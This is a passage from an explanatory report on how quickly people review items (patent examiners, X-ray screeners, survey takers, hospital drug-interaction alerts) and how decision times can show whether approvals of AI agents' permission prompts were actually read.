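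Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were of below-average quality. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), the study covered 1.4 million applications. Grade 14 examiners had a 29% higher grant rate than grade 7 examiners, and Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling examination times would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

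This study is stronger than a comparison of fast and slow examiners because it follows the same examiners over time. The 29% gap between grades could arise simply because the office promotes, or manages to keep, examiners who like to grant patents, but such selection can't explain a change in one examiner's behaviour after a promotion.

Promotion changes more than the time examiners have, however. Promoted examiners also have more experience, and some may grant more patents because they have become better at recognising good ones. A higher grant rate therefore doesn't prove that examiners made more mistakes, just as a high approval rate proves nothing about a reviewer. The extra patents were of below-average quality, which suggests that having less time led to mistakes, but examiners who relax their standards for any reason will admit weaker applications first. Experience alone is still an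 unlikely explanation, because if it had made up for the lost hours, examiners would have had no reason to let weaker applications through.

Frakes and Wasserman point to a legal rule that helps to explain why examiners with less time granted more patents rather than refusing more. The patent office presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a ground for rejection is likely to grant the patent. Permission prompts also favor approval in practice, because "Yes" lets the task continue and "No" holds it up. Where approval is the easy default, a shortage of time will mostly lower the catch rate. If a system refused whatever the reviewer had not finished checking, a shortage of time would mostly raise the false-alarm rate.

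### What happens when bad items are rare

An inspector who finds nothing has to decide when to give up. Drury and Watson derive the best moment by weighing the value of finding a fault against the cost of the inspector's time. With *p* included, their result is:

best stopping time = *T* × ln(*b* × *p* × *R* / *T*)

Here *b* is the share of bad items, as before, and *R* is the value of catching one, in seconds of the reviewer's time. Suppose *R* is 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, and keep *T* = 20 and *p* = 0.9.

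| Share of bad items | Best stopping time | Bad items found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 108 seconds | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 76 seconds | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 30 seconds | 70% |
| 1 in 450 or fewer | 0 seconds | None |

A person who followed this rule would search for less than a third as long when the share of bad items fell from 50% to 1%, and would miss 30% of the bad items instead of 10%. Drury and Watson use the calculation to show the pressures on inspectors, not to recommend putting a price on an air crash. They report that people doing inspection tasks tend to choose when to stop in much this way.

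Experiments confirm that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reviews the work that Wolfe and his colleagues began in 2005. They showed volunteers cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage and asked them to find tools. A tool was present in 2% of the images in one condition and 50% in the other. The volunteers missed a significantly larger share of the tools when tools were rare, and also raised fewer false alarms.

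The drop in false alarms shows that shorter searches only partly explain the effect. If the volunteers had only become worse at telling tools from clutter, they would not have raised fewer false alarms. Wolfe attributes much of the effect to a criterion shift, in which people who expect to find nothing demand stronger evidence before they report something, and so might look straight at a tool and dismiss it.

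Wolfe's group then tested radiologists with 100 breast X-rays, half of them showing cancer. Radiologists read the images either as a set in the laboratory or, with their consent, mixed into the hospital's normal screening work over many months. North American screening programmes find only three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened. The radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in normal work, more than twice the share they missed in the laboratory, and again raised somewhat fewer false alarms.

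The hospital and the laboratory differed in more than the share of cancers. In the laboratory, radiologists knew they were taking part in a test and had no waiting list of patients, which may explain part of the difference in results. The experiments with volunteers don't have this weakness, and the group found the same pattern among newly trained airport screeners and among cytologists, who look for cancer in cell samples. Wolfe suggests rarity might account for perhaps half the errors in breast screening.

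### Rare faults in agent approvals

These experiments didn't test people approving an AI agent's actions, but the conditions are similar. Most permission prompts are probably for harmless actions, and a developer who has seen hundreds of them has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. If the prevalence effect carries over, experiments with many bad items will overstate the share that reviewers catch in daily use. Half the requests were unsafe in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, and 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's went beyond the task. We can't simply apply the doubling of misses that Wolfe reports to these results, because participants who saw the conventional prompt already missed 55% of the unsafe requests, and that rate can't double.

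Decision times are likely to fall as reviewers learn how seldom anything is wrong. This can be a sensible use of each reviewer's time, and it can happen without carelessness or fatigue. The organisation may still miss problems that matter far more to it than to the reviewer, since the reviewer has to spend the extra time and the harm from a missed item may fall on someone else.

Automated checks could change this by removing harmless requests before anybody sees them. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 requests are bad, and that a filter lets 9,800 run without review, including 2 of the bad ones. The reviewer then sees 200 requests, 8 of them bad, so the share of bad requests rises from 0.1% to 4%. With the values used above, the best stopping time rises from zero to 58 seconds, and the reviewer would find 85% of the 8 bad requests. The calculation assumes that reviewers notice the higher share, and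 it doesn't count the 2 bad requests that the filter let through.

Wolfe's group also tried to correct the effect directly, but most of the remedies they tested in the laboratory failed. One that helped was a short practice session in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right. They then missed fewer targets in a session where targets were rare and they got no feedback. Wolfe found some evidence that the method also works with airport screeners, but as of 2016 his group had not had the chance to try it in radiology.

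## Deciding when an approval was too fast to have been read

Reviewers who hurry usually catch less, but some approvals come too quickly for the reviewer to have taken in the request. These take less than the floor time, the shortest time in which a person could read and judge the request. An analyst can set the floor time from reading speed, from the pattern of many people's response times, or by adopting a fixed cutoff. The three methods can give floor times several seconds apart for the same request.

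### A floor from reading speed

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, or about four words a second. At that speed, a 60-word request takes 15 seconds to read, and a reviewer who approves it after 2 seconds has had time to read about 8 words. Reviews averaging 1.2 seconds, the figure in an insurance claims dispute covered in a later section, leave time for about 5 words.

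The calculation is:

floor time in seconds = 60 × number of words / reading speed in words a minute

A minimum reading time based on the average speed would be too long, because many careful readers are faster. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute. *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a review of research on speed reading, gives a normal range of about 200 to 400 for educated adults and finds little evidence that anyone can read much faster with good comprehension. A minimum based on 400 words a minute will therefore flag few reviewers who read everything.

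| Words in the request | Time at 238 words a minute | Time at 400 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 s | 1.5 s |
| 60 | 15 s | 9 s |
| 250 | 63 s | 38 s |

Someone who reads 300 words a minute finishes a 60-word request in 12 seconds. A time cutoff based on the average reading speed would wrongly flag that person's approval as careless, which a cutoff based on a faster speed would avoid.

The count should include only words that are new to the reviewer, leaving out headings and button labels that appear on every prompt. The analyst should then compare the floor with the whole decision time, including pauses. If the whole decision time is below the floor, the active time must be too, whatever idle cutoff the analyst uses.

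A reviewer who gets through 60 words in three seconds was probably scanning. Brysbaert found no evidence that people have different reading "gears", apart from the difference between reading and scanning. Scanning may still be enough to check one detail in a familiar layout, such as the recipient of an email.

The main weakness of this method is that the number of words on the prompt can be a poor guide to how much the reviewer has to judge. The minimum reading time for `python3 setup.py` is about a third of a second, however long the script is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports it analysed. Reading speeds for prose also don't apply to code, and the calculation allows no time for thinking about what the words mean. These errors make the minimum too low, so a reviewer can exceed it and still have had too little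 time.

### A floor from an early peak in response times

Testing researchers have a similar problem with students who click an answer without reading the question. Wise (2017), in *Rapid‐guessing behavior*, calls very fast responses rapid guesses and treats them as a sign that the test taker has disengaged. Rapid guessing often starts as students run out of time if the result matters to them, but is scattered through the test if it doesn't.

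If many people answer the same question, the rapid guesses may form a narrow peak in the first few seconds, well before the broad peak of people who are working on the answer. The analyst can put the threshold in the dip between the peaks. Suppose that reviewers make 1,000 decisions on database changes of about 60 words, each of which they are seeing for the first time:

| Decision time | Number of decisions |
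|---|---|
| Under 1 s | 40 |
| 1 to 2 s | 210 |
| 2 to 4 s | 90 |
| 4 to 8 s | 30 |
| 8 to 16 s | 160 |
| 16 to 32 s | 290 |
| 32 to 64 s | 140 |
| Over 64 s | 40 |

Each interval is twice as long as the one before, so the slow cases don't stretch the chart. The dip is between 4 and 8 seconds. A 4-second threshold flags 340 decisions, and the 9-second minimum based on reading speed would flag at least 370.

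Where there is no clear dip, researchers often use a share of the average time. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a threshold of 10% of the average time for the question, up to a maximum of 10 seconds. When *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* used the 10% rule, the thresholds ranged from 1.8 to 5.2 seconds, with a median of about 3. The average for the invented decisions is about 20 seconds, so the threshold is 2 seconds and flags only 250 decisions. The fast decisions pull the average down; without the 340 fastest, it would be about 30 seconds and the threshold would be 3.

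Wise and Kong used these thresholds to give each person a score called response time effort, which is the share of questions on which the person took at least the threshold time. A reviewer who did so on 70 of 100 requests would score 0.7. Students with low scores tend to do worse on the test, which supports treating the score as a measure of effort.

The score can hide a change during a session. In *The Onset of Rapid-Guessing Behavior Over the Course of Testing Time*, Lindner, Lüdtke and Nagy (2019) modelled when pupils started to guess rapidly, using data from 401 German fifth and sixth graders who took a 36-question science test. The same approach could show whether fast approvals begin late in a reviewer's day.

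Researchers can't observe rapid guessing directly, so they look at answers as well as response times. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* explains that rapid guessers are right about as often as chance would predict, which is 25% on a question with four options, and that methods using both answers and times are more effective. Similarly, reviewers who approve requests without evaluating them should have a catch rate no higher than their false-alarm rate. If reviewers who decide in under 4 seconds reject 40% of the bad requests and 2% of the good ones, they noticed something, and 4 seconds is too high a threshold for marking where evaluation stops. This check needs items whose right answer is known, such as planted errors, which a later section covers.

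This method needs many decisions on similar items, and it works only if some reviewers take their time. If nearly everybody rushes, the decision times form a single peak with nothing to compare it with. Repeats of a familiar command can also produce an early peak, so the analyst should leave them out.

### Fixed cutoffs from survey research

Survey researchers look for people who tick boxes without reading the statements. A common measure, the page time index, counts the questionnaire pages that a person answered in less than two seconds per item. Bowling, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested it in three studies with 1,056 participants.

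A fixed cutoff is easy to apply because it needs no data on other people. Two seconds is plausible for a survey, since an average reader gets through about eight words in that time and many survey statements are no longer than that. But the same cutoff would not flag an approval of the 60-word request after 2.1 seconds as too fast.

Even among surveys, the best cutoff varies. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* analysed 33,626 short questionnaires and found a median time of 3.9 seconds per item. People rarely feel anxious and relaxed at the same moment, so careful answers to those two items should move in opposite directions. This relationship disappeared only in the 0.13% of questionnaires completed at one second per item or less. A two-second cutoff would have flagged some people whose answers made sense. *The effectiveness of warning statements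 in reducing careless responding* notes that researchers have not agreed on a cutoff.

A cutoff can also miss most of the bad answers. The Pew Research Center looked for bogus respondents, people who gave false answers or should not have been in the survey at all, among 62,639 participants. It defined speeding as finishing in under three minutes when the median was seven. Speeding was a warning sign, since 13% of the bogus respondents were speeders compared with 1.5% of all respondents, but the cutoff missed the other 87% of the bogus respondents. Many of them seemed to be trying hard to give acceptable answers, and those recruited through a crowdsourcing platform had a median time of 701 seconds, compared with 489 for the other respondents there.

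Earlier experiments were more encouraging. *Careless responding detection revisited* found response times very effective at separating careless respondents from careful ones. Speed is probably best at detecting people who want to finish quickly and much worse at detecting those with a reason to look diligent, who may include reviewers who know that someone is checking their times.

Survey researchers often combine several signs. *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* applied the two-second rule to eight pages and added eight absurd statements, such as "I can teleport across time and space", and three items that told people which answer to choose, for a total of 19 possible flags per person.

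### How quickly people answer warnings and permission prompts

In May 2013, Google Chrome recorded how long its users spent on warnings that a website's security certificate was faulty. The timer started only when the warning came to the front of a tab. Among people who ignored the warning and went on to the site, 47% decided within about 1.5 seconds, enough time to read around six words. The same share of those who left decided within about 3.5 seconds.

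The times of the people who went on formed one large peak at about 1.3 seconds, apart from about 2% of clicks in the first 0.4 seconds. An analyst looking for a separate early peak might have flagged only that 2%, although most of the others had time to read only a few more words.

People also clicked faster on the kinds of error they saw most often:

| Certificate error | Share of warnings | Users who went on | About half of them went on within |
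|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer not trusted | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 s |
| Name does not match the site | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 s |
| Certificate expired | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 s |

This pattern fits warning fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings they see repeatedly. But many of the warnings were false alarms. An earlier study had found that 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites triggered a warning because they were misconfigured, so continuing quickly may often have been the right choice. The data don't show which sites were dangerous, so we can't tell how many of the quick decisions were mistakes.

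*Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people's response to a warning was weaker the second time they saw it and kept weakening with each repetition, which suggests that attention drops almost immediately. The effect was stronger for security warnings than for ordinary software messages. Attention recovered after a period without warnings.

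Recent experiments have measured longer times for AI agents' permission prompts. In Yan's simulated day, the 34 participants who had to approve or reject every action spent an average of 142.1 seconds on 18 prompts, or 7.9 seconds each. They rejected 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and about 6% of those the task required. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. About eight seconds was thus enough for many people to judge a short description in plain language.

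Participants who saw the conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took about twice as long and still missed more than half of the unsafe requests, but their task was harder. A minimum decision time set for one kind of prompt may therefore not suit another.

Participants in both experiments knew they were in a study, and approvals in daily work may be quicker. Salerno and colleagues found that 33.6% of their survey respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, mainly because the requests were familiar. They think the true share is probably higher, since people may not notice or admit the change.

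### When a fast decision may be sound

Radiologists provide the best evidence that experts can learn something from an image almost instantly. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, tested 23 radiologists on breast X-rays shown only for a moment. Some of the X-rays had been reported as normal, but the women were diagnosed with cancer at a later screening. The radiologists detected abnormality better than chance. Their first impression, which researchers call the gist, may reflect the texture of the whole breast as well as a visible lump.

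*Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* found that radiologists predicted risk about as well with half a second as with no time limit, while people without training were at chance in both conditions. A fast decision therefore doesn't show that an expert saw nothing, and extra time doesn't help someone who can't recognise the signs.

These studies don't show that half a second is enough to read a scan. They tested a general impression of abnormality, which is different from finding a particular lump, and Sokolovskaya's radiologists made more major misses when they reported at double speed. "Better than chance" can also be a low standard, since someone who flags 60% of the abnormal scans and 40% of the normal ones meets it while missing four in ten abnormal scans.

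Quick impressions are also inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists saw the same images for half a second on two occasions. Their agreement with their own earlier answers was scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and at least 0.75 is good. None reached 0.75, and only 13 reached 0.6. Agreement between radiologists was 0.31. A quick impression is therefore a weak reason to approve, though it may be a good reason to look again.

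Having already checked the same command is a stronger defence of a fast approval. A developer who has checked a test command once can approve an identical one in a second without losing anything, unless the files it runs have changed. But a reviewer may recognise the look of the prompt and miss a change in its content. `rm -rf build/*` deletes the contents of the `build` folder, but `rm -rf build /*`, with one extra space, tries to delete nearly everything on the computer. An analyst can test the defence by comparing a reviewer's times on exact repeats with their times on new commands that look similar. If both take one second, earlier checking can't explain the speed on the new ones.

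Reviewers may also have read the content before the prompt appeared. Wang and colleagues describe systems that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step, and note that the coding agent Devin asks for approval of a plan and later of the finished code change. A reviewer who studied the plan for five minutes might need little time for a step that follows it exactly. But the plan may leave out details, and the finished code may depart from it, so the word count should exclude only text that also appeared in the plan.

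### What a breach of the floor establishes

An approval below the floor shows that the reviewer did not read all of the request between its appearance and the click. To conclude that the reviewer approved it without reading it, the analyst needs to know more:

- The reviewer had not seen the content before, in an earlier prompt, a plan, the agent's running output or another tool.
- The request contained enough new text that the floor is several seconds long, well above the time a person needs to react and press a button.
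- Both timestamps are reliable, and the timer started when the content became visible.
- The decision was an approval. A reviewer can properly reject a request after seeing one unacceptable line, without reading the rest.

If all of these hold, the analyst can estimate how much the reviewer might have missed. In 2 seconds, an average reader covers about 8 words of a 60-word request, and someone reading 400 words a minute covers about 13. If a dangerous detail is equally likely to be anywhere in the text, the chance of reaching it by reading from the top is 13% for the average reader and 22% for the faster one. Reviewers who know where to look could do better, and any reviewer may misjudge the detail after reading it.

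The reading-time floor is little help with many permission prompts because the commands are short. Almost nobody can press a button faster than they can read `python3 setup.py`, so even a reviewer who approves everything would stay above the floor. Short alerts in hospital software, the subject of the next section, have the same problem. For short items, the analyst needs to know whether the reviewer opened the script or other material behind the prompt, and whether their decisions distinguish bad items from good ones.

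A single breach of the floor may be an accidental click, but breaches on most of the long, new requests a reviewer approves are much harder to excuse. The response time effort score shows this pattern. A breach shows that the reviewer didn't read the text, but not that the approval was wrong, so a sensible next step is to have somebody else read those requests in full and count how many should have been rejected.

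## Dwell time on drug-interaction alerts in hospital records

Hospital prescribing software shows doctors short warnings, the best known of which are drug-interaction alerts. These appear when someone orders a drug that could react badly with another the patient takes. Many doctors see the warnings repeatedly, so a minimum time based on reading speed is a poor test of whether they evaluated any one of them. Researchers have been timing responses to these and similar alerts for more than ten years, which is probably the longest use of dwell time (the time an item stays on the screen) as a measure of attention in everyday work.

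### How an alert interrupts a prescription

A drug-interaction alert appears while a prescriber is choosing a drug or a pharmacist is dispensing it. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the alert explains the interaction and the harm it could cause, and often recommends monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping one of the drugs. Most of these alerts are interruptive, meaning the prescriber has to respond before going on. The prescriber can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert and go ahead despite it.

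Suppose a patient stops one blood thinner on Monday and starts another on Thursday. A system that checks the previous 14 days finds both drugs and warns against combining them, but the prescriber can safely override the alert. If another patient is taking both drugs at once and is in danger of serious bleeding, the prescriber sees the same alert and may close it just as fast. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode more than 90% of alerts about two blood thinners because the system had matched prescriptions that did not overlap.

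High override rates are normal. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a range of 49% to 96% from earlier research, and the clinicians in that study accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, doctors overrode 92.3% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

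The override rate depends partly on the software. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that doctors at a Seoul hospital overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million medication alerts of all kinds. The alerts appeared as a line of text under the order and required no response, so the study counted an override whenever the doctor left the order unchanged. Such a system can't record dwell time because the doctor has no box to close.

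### Calculating dwell time from old logs

McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2015), in *Alert dwell time*, introduced dwell time to make up for the limits of override rates. They used three years of a hospital's log files to calculate the time between the system generating each drug-interaction alert and the prescriber dismissing it. This gave them dwell times for 25,965 alerts about 777 different interactions.

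The median dwell time was 8 seconds, long enough for an average reader to cover about 32 words. Times ranged from 1 second to 4,913 seconds (82 minutes). In the longest case, the prescriber had presumably left the alert open and done something else. A few such cases hardly affect a median, but they would distort an average unless the analyst applied an idle cutoff.

Baysari, Zheng and colleagues report in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* that the ten most frequent alerts, which made up a third of the total, had a median time of 7 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for alerts that appeared only once. Familiarity may explain the difference, but the alerts were different, and the common ones may have been easier to judge. Residents, doctors still in training, took longer than other prescribers.

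Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, timed about 1.2 million alerts over 17 months at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. They left out drug-interaction alerts because they couldn't time them accurately, so their results describe other kinds of pop-up alert. Doctors and other prescribers closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds.

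| Inpatient alert | Median dwell time | Middle half of dwell times |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data, such as a patient's weight | 2.1 s | 1.4 to 3.2 s |
| Billing and documentation | 2.6 s | 2.3 to 4.3 s |
| Forgotten action | 2.2 s | 1.3 to 3.5 s |
| Patient safety | 5.2 s | 2.3 to 11.7 s |

A fast reader needs about a second to read one seven-word alert, which tells the doctor to offer sunglasses to a patient whose eyes are dilated, and about four seconds to read a 26-word safety alert about a patient who has both a blood thinner and an epidural. Prescribers closed a quarter of inpatient safety alerts within 2.3 seconds, but the published figures don't show whether those were the longer alerts.

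Safety alerts may have stayed open longer because prescribers took them more seriously, but they were also rarer and, as Elias and colleagues note, more likely to require a typed explanation or a changed order. Inpatient alerts that required a typed or menu response had a median dwell time of 7.1 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for alerts that prescribers could accept with one click. Prescribers used some of the extra five seconds to type or choose from the menu, so not all of the difference was thinking time.

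Elias and colleagues also added up the time each prescriber spent on alerts. The median was 49 seconds a month on inpatient alerts and 28 seconds on outpatient ones. The busiest 5% of prescribers averaged 169 alerts a month and spent about 13 minutes on them. The researchers concluded that the time itself was unlikely to cause alert fatigue (warning fatigue in hospitals) and suggested that the interruptions matter more.

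### Overload, habit or sound judgement

Researchers offer three main explanations for overrides, and each predicts something different about dwell time when the same alert returns.

| Explanation | Why the prescriber overrides | What should happen to dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | There are too many alerts to sort the useful ones from the rest | It falls when alerts pile up and recovers in quieter periods, even for unfamiliar alerts |
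| Learned habit | Closing the alert has become automatic | It falls with repetition, whichever patient the alert is about |
| Sound judgement | The prescriber knows the interaction and has a good reason to go ahead | It falls for a patient the prescriber has already considered, and rises for a new patient with a different risk |

A fall in dwell time as an alert becomes familiar could reflect either habit or sound judgement. To tell them apart, an analyst has to compare how prescribers respond when the alert matters with how they respond when it doesn't.

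Ancker and colleagues compared overload with desensitisation, their term for declining responsiveness to a repeated alert. They studied 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.3 million reminders for care such as vaccines and cancer screening. The researchers measured whether clinicians accepted alerts but did not measure dwell time.

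- Clinicians who saw more patients or had more appointments were no less likely to accept reminders.
- With each additional reminder per appointment, the likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower.
- With each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year, it was 10% lower.
- Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders, tracked across 46 clinicians, did not decline over time.

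Results for drug alerts were similar but weaker, since acceptance was already so low that it could hardly fall. Ancker and colleagues took the results as evidence for overload and against desensitisation. But they compared different clinicians, whose patients and habits also differed, so the 30% figure doesn't show that one more reminder would make the same clinician accept fewer. Six reminders are also a small basis for ruling out desensitisation.

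The result for repeated alerts is also consistent with sound judgement. About a third of a typical clinician's drug alerts repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. A clinician who had already considered the interaction had good reason to dismiss the repeat.

Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) found more direct support for overload in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, which placed observers on three heart wards in London. Prescribers overrode 80% of 56 alerts during ward rounds, when a team moves quickly from bed to bed, and 51% of 63 alerts at other times. The gap was widest for a reminder to assess the patient's risk of blood clots, which they overrode 14 times out of 15 on ward rounds and 6 out of 19 otherwise. Many of the overrides on ward rounds may have been postponements, because staff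 usually completed these assessments in the afternoon.

Studies that follow alerts over time give mixed evidence that doctors override them out of habit. At the Seoul hospital, the override rate began to rise after about a year and was on average about five percentage points higher in the last six months of the study than in the first twelve. Doctors who received more alerts had larger increases. Cha and colleagues could not tell how many of the additional overrides were mistakes.

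Elias and colleagues followed a new alert about uncontrolled blood pressure that asked doctors to choose a response from a list or type one. The median dwell time was 10 seconds in the first two months, fell to 6 seconds in the third and stayed there. Doctors may have begun to answer automatically, or they may have learned where to find the right option. Because the dwell time stopped falling after the third month, learning the form explains the change at least as well as a growing habit does.

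### An experiment with known answers

Baysari and colleagues could compare dwell time with accuracy because they wrote the cases themselves. They asked 127 university students to enter 60 medication orders in a training version of a hospital prescribing system, with alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders. All the students then entered another 20 orders and saw the same ten alerts. Five of these alerts pointed to real errors, and the students should have cancelled those orders. The other five were irrelevant.

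| Orders with alerts in the first part | Median dwell time on the ten later alerts | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.6 s | 86.7% |
| 50% | 10.8 s | 91.1% |
| 80% | 10.2 s | 86.2% |

Students who had seen more alerts spent about a third less time on the later ones but were about as accurate. Across all the later alerts, dwell time was not associated with correct responses. Students did not spend longer on alerts when more of their earlier ones had been relevant.

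The researchers suggest that students learned they didn't need to read the alerts, because clicking past one had no consequences for them. But if the students had stopped reading, their accuracy should have fallen. They may instead have become quicker at finding the important part of a familiar alert.

The odds of a correct response were 4.5 times higher when the student should have overridden the alert than when the student should have cancelled the order. With 88% of responses correct overall, that works out at roughly 95% correct for irrelevant alerts and 81% for real errors. Dwell times did not reveal this difference in accuracy.

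The experiment is a limited guide to hospital work. The students had little clinical knowledge, and the facts they needed to answer were on the screen or on a task sheet. They were also right so often that a modest benefit from longer reading would have been hard to detect.

### Whether the overrides were justified

To judge whether doctors were right to override an alert, researchers usually look at the doctors' stated reasons or the patients' records. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, the most common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient (33%), that the doctor would adjust the dose (27%) and that the patient had already tolerated the combination (26%). *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists similar reasons. A doctor in a hurry can choose one of these sensible-sounding reasons from a menu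 without thinking.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes a way to check the reasons prescribers give for overriding alerts. A pharmacist examined patient records for 338 overrides to see whether they supported the prescriber's reason. "Will monitor as recommended" counted only if someone ordered the test within a set period. "Patient has already tolerated combination" counted only if the patient had been taking the newer drug for at least five half-lives (a half-life is the time the body takes to remove half of a dose). A doctor independently reviewed 80 of the records, and the two reviewers agreed closely. Their criteria depend on the patient's treatment, not on how long the prescriber spent on the alert.

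*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* suggests that prescribers can make good decisions while accepting very few alerts. Prescribers accepted only 11.8% of alerts for very severe interactions, and the researchers judged most of the overrides justified, partly because pharmacists recommended a change in just 3.2% of cases. For some alerts, the prescriber had already arranged the recommended heart test. However, the pharmacists' verdict is weaker evidence that the overrides were justified, because they may have shared the prescribers' habits. They saw the same frequent alerts and also overrode more than 90% of the two most common kinds.

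Few studies connect the two lines of research. Elias and colleagues could not determine whether time spent on an alert was related to any change in the patient's care. These studies recorded both a dwell time and a verdict on the same decision only for the students in Baysari's experiment.

A recent study of antibiotic prescribing shows that an alert can have an effect even when prescribers respond to it quickly. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* compared prescriptions for sinus infections before and after a hospital system switched on an alert. The share of patients who received the best treatment rose from 7% to 30%, although prescribers took a median of only 7 seconds to acknowledge the alert. The study had no randomised comparison group, but advice on relieving symptoms, which the alert was not meant to change, stayed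 about the same, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation.

Dwell time can also miss evaluation that happens after the alert closes. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts that primary care doctors could open when they chose. After 208 of them, the doctor went straight to the patient's record, and the doctors spent a median of 64 seconds on that patient in the five minutes after opening the alert. A prescriber who closes a pop-up in two seconds and then checks the patient's blood tests has scrutinised the order, but the dwell time doesn't include that check.

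### What hospitals can use dwell times for

Dwell times are most useful for judging alerts. If hundreds of prescribers close the same alert faster than anyone could read it, the text probably has little effect, whether they are ignoring it or already know what it contains. Elias and colleagues recommend that hospitals reconsider any alert that prescribers routinely close in under two seconds. Prescribers at Duke closed a quarter of inpatient alerts that fast.

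A short dwell time doesn't show what is wrong with an alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* points out that faulty logic or outdated medical content can also cause overrides. Alerts may also exist for reasons other than improving treatment. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations, while the people who received it wanted it to improve treatment. Several members of McDaniel's team later worked on *Optimizing Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Using a Multidimensional Approach* (Daniels, Burlison and colleagues, 2019), which combined alert statistics with an advisory group and surveys of clinicians to find low-value interaction alerts.

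A longer dwell time is not always better. Baysari and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded faster to better-designed alerts. If a hospital rewrote a confusing alert and the median dwell time fell from 8 seconds to 5, the hospital would need to know whether prescribing had improved before it could call the change a success or a failure.

Using dwell time to judge an individual prescriber is much harder. On the London wards, senior doctors generally made the decisions during rounds, and junior staff entered them and saw the alerts. The senior doctors often did not know an alert had appeared. A two-second override may therefore come from a junior doctor entering a colleague's carefully considered decision, or from one who has stopped looking at alerts. One prescriber in Bell's interviews admitted to "clicking without sometimes looking" after entering many drugs, and had once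 failed to prescribe a patient's potassium as a result.

Comparisons between groups of prescribers are also unreliable. Residents in McDaniel's study looked at alerts for longer than other prescribers. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that in the emergency department of the Seoul hospital, residents overrode 64% of alerts and senior faculty 56%. The studies come from different hospitals and can't be combined, but they give some reason not to assume that prescribers who look at alerts for longer are more likely to heed them.

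A patient's record can resolve questions that dwell time leaves open. The records of the two patients on blood thinners would show whether the prescriptions overlapped and whether anyone had ordered the recommended tests.

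## Why a long decision time does not show careful thought

A prescriber who keeps an alert open for thirty seconds is not necessarily more careful than one who closes it in three. The thirty seconds may include a phone call or a search for the important line in a crowded box. Even if the prescriber spends all that time thinking, the case may take that long only because it is unclear, and people make more mistakes on unclear cases. A long decision time can therefore accompany either very good or very poor decisions.

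### How the drift-diffusion model works

Psychologists often explain the speed and accuracy of choices between two options with Roger Ratcliff's drift-diffusion model, which describes how somebody weighs evidence that points both ways. The search model from industrial inspection instead describes how long it takes to find a fault.

Suppose a reviewer has to approve or reject an agent's request to send a file. The recipient is familiar, which favours approval, but the file is larger than expected, which favours rejection. In the model, the reviewer keeps a running total of the evidence that starts at zero, rises with evidence for the right answer and falls with evidence for the wrong one. The reviewer decides as soon as the total reaches either +*a* (a correct decision) or −*a* (a mistake).

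Two quantities control what happens:

- The drift, *v*, is the average movement towards the right answer in each unit of time. It stands for how clear the evidence is to this reviewer. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* explains that it depends on both the person and the item, so either expertise or a better prompt can raise it.
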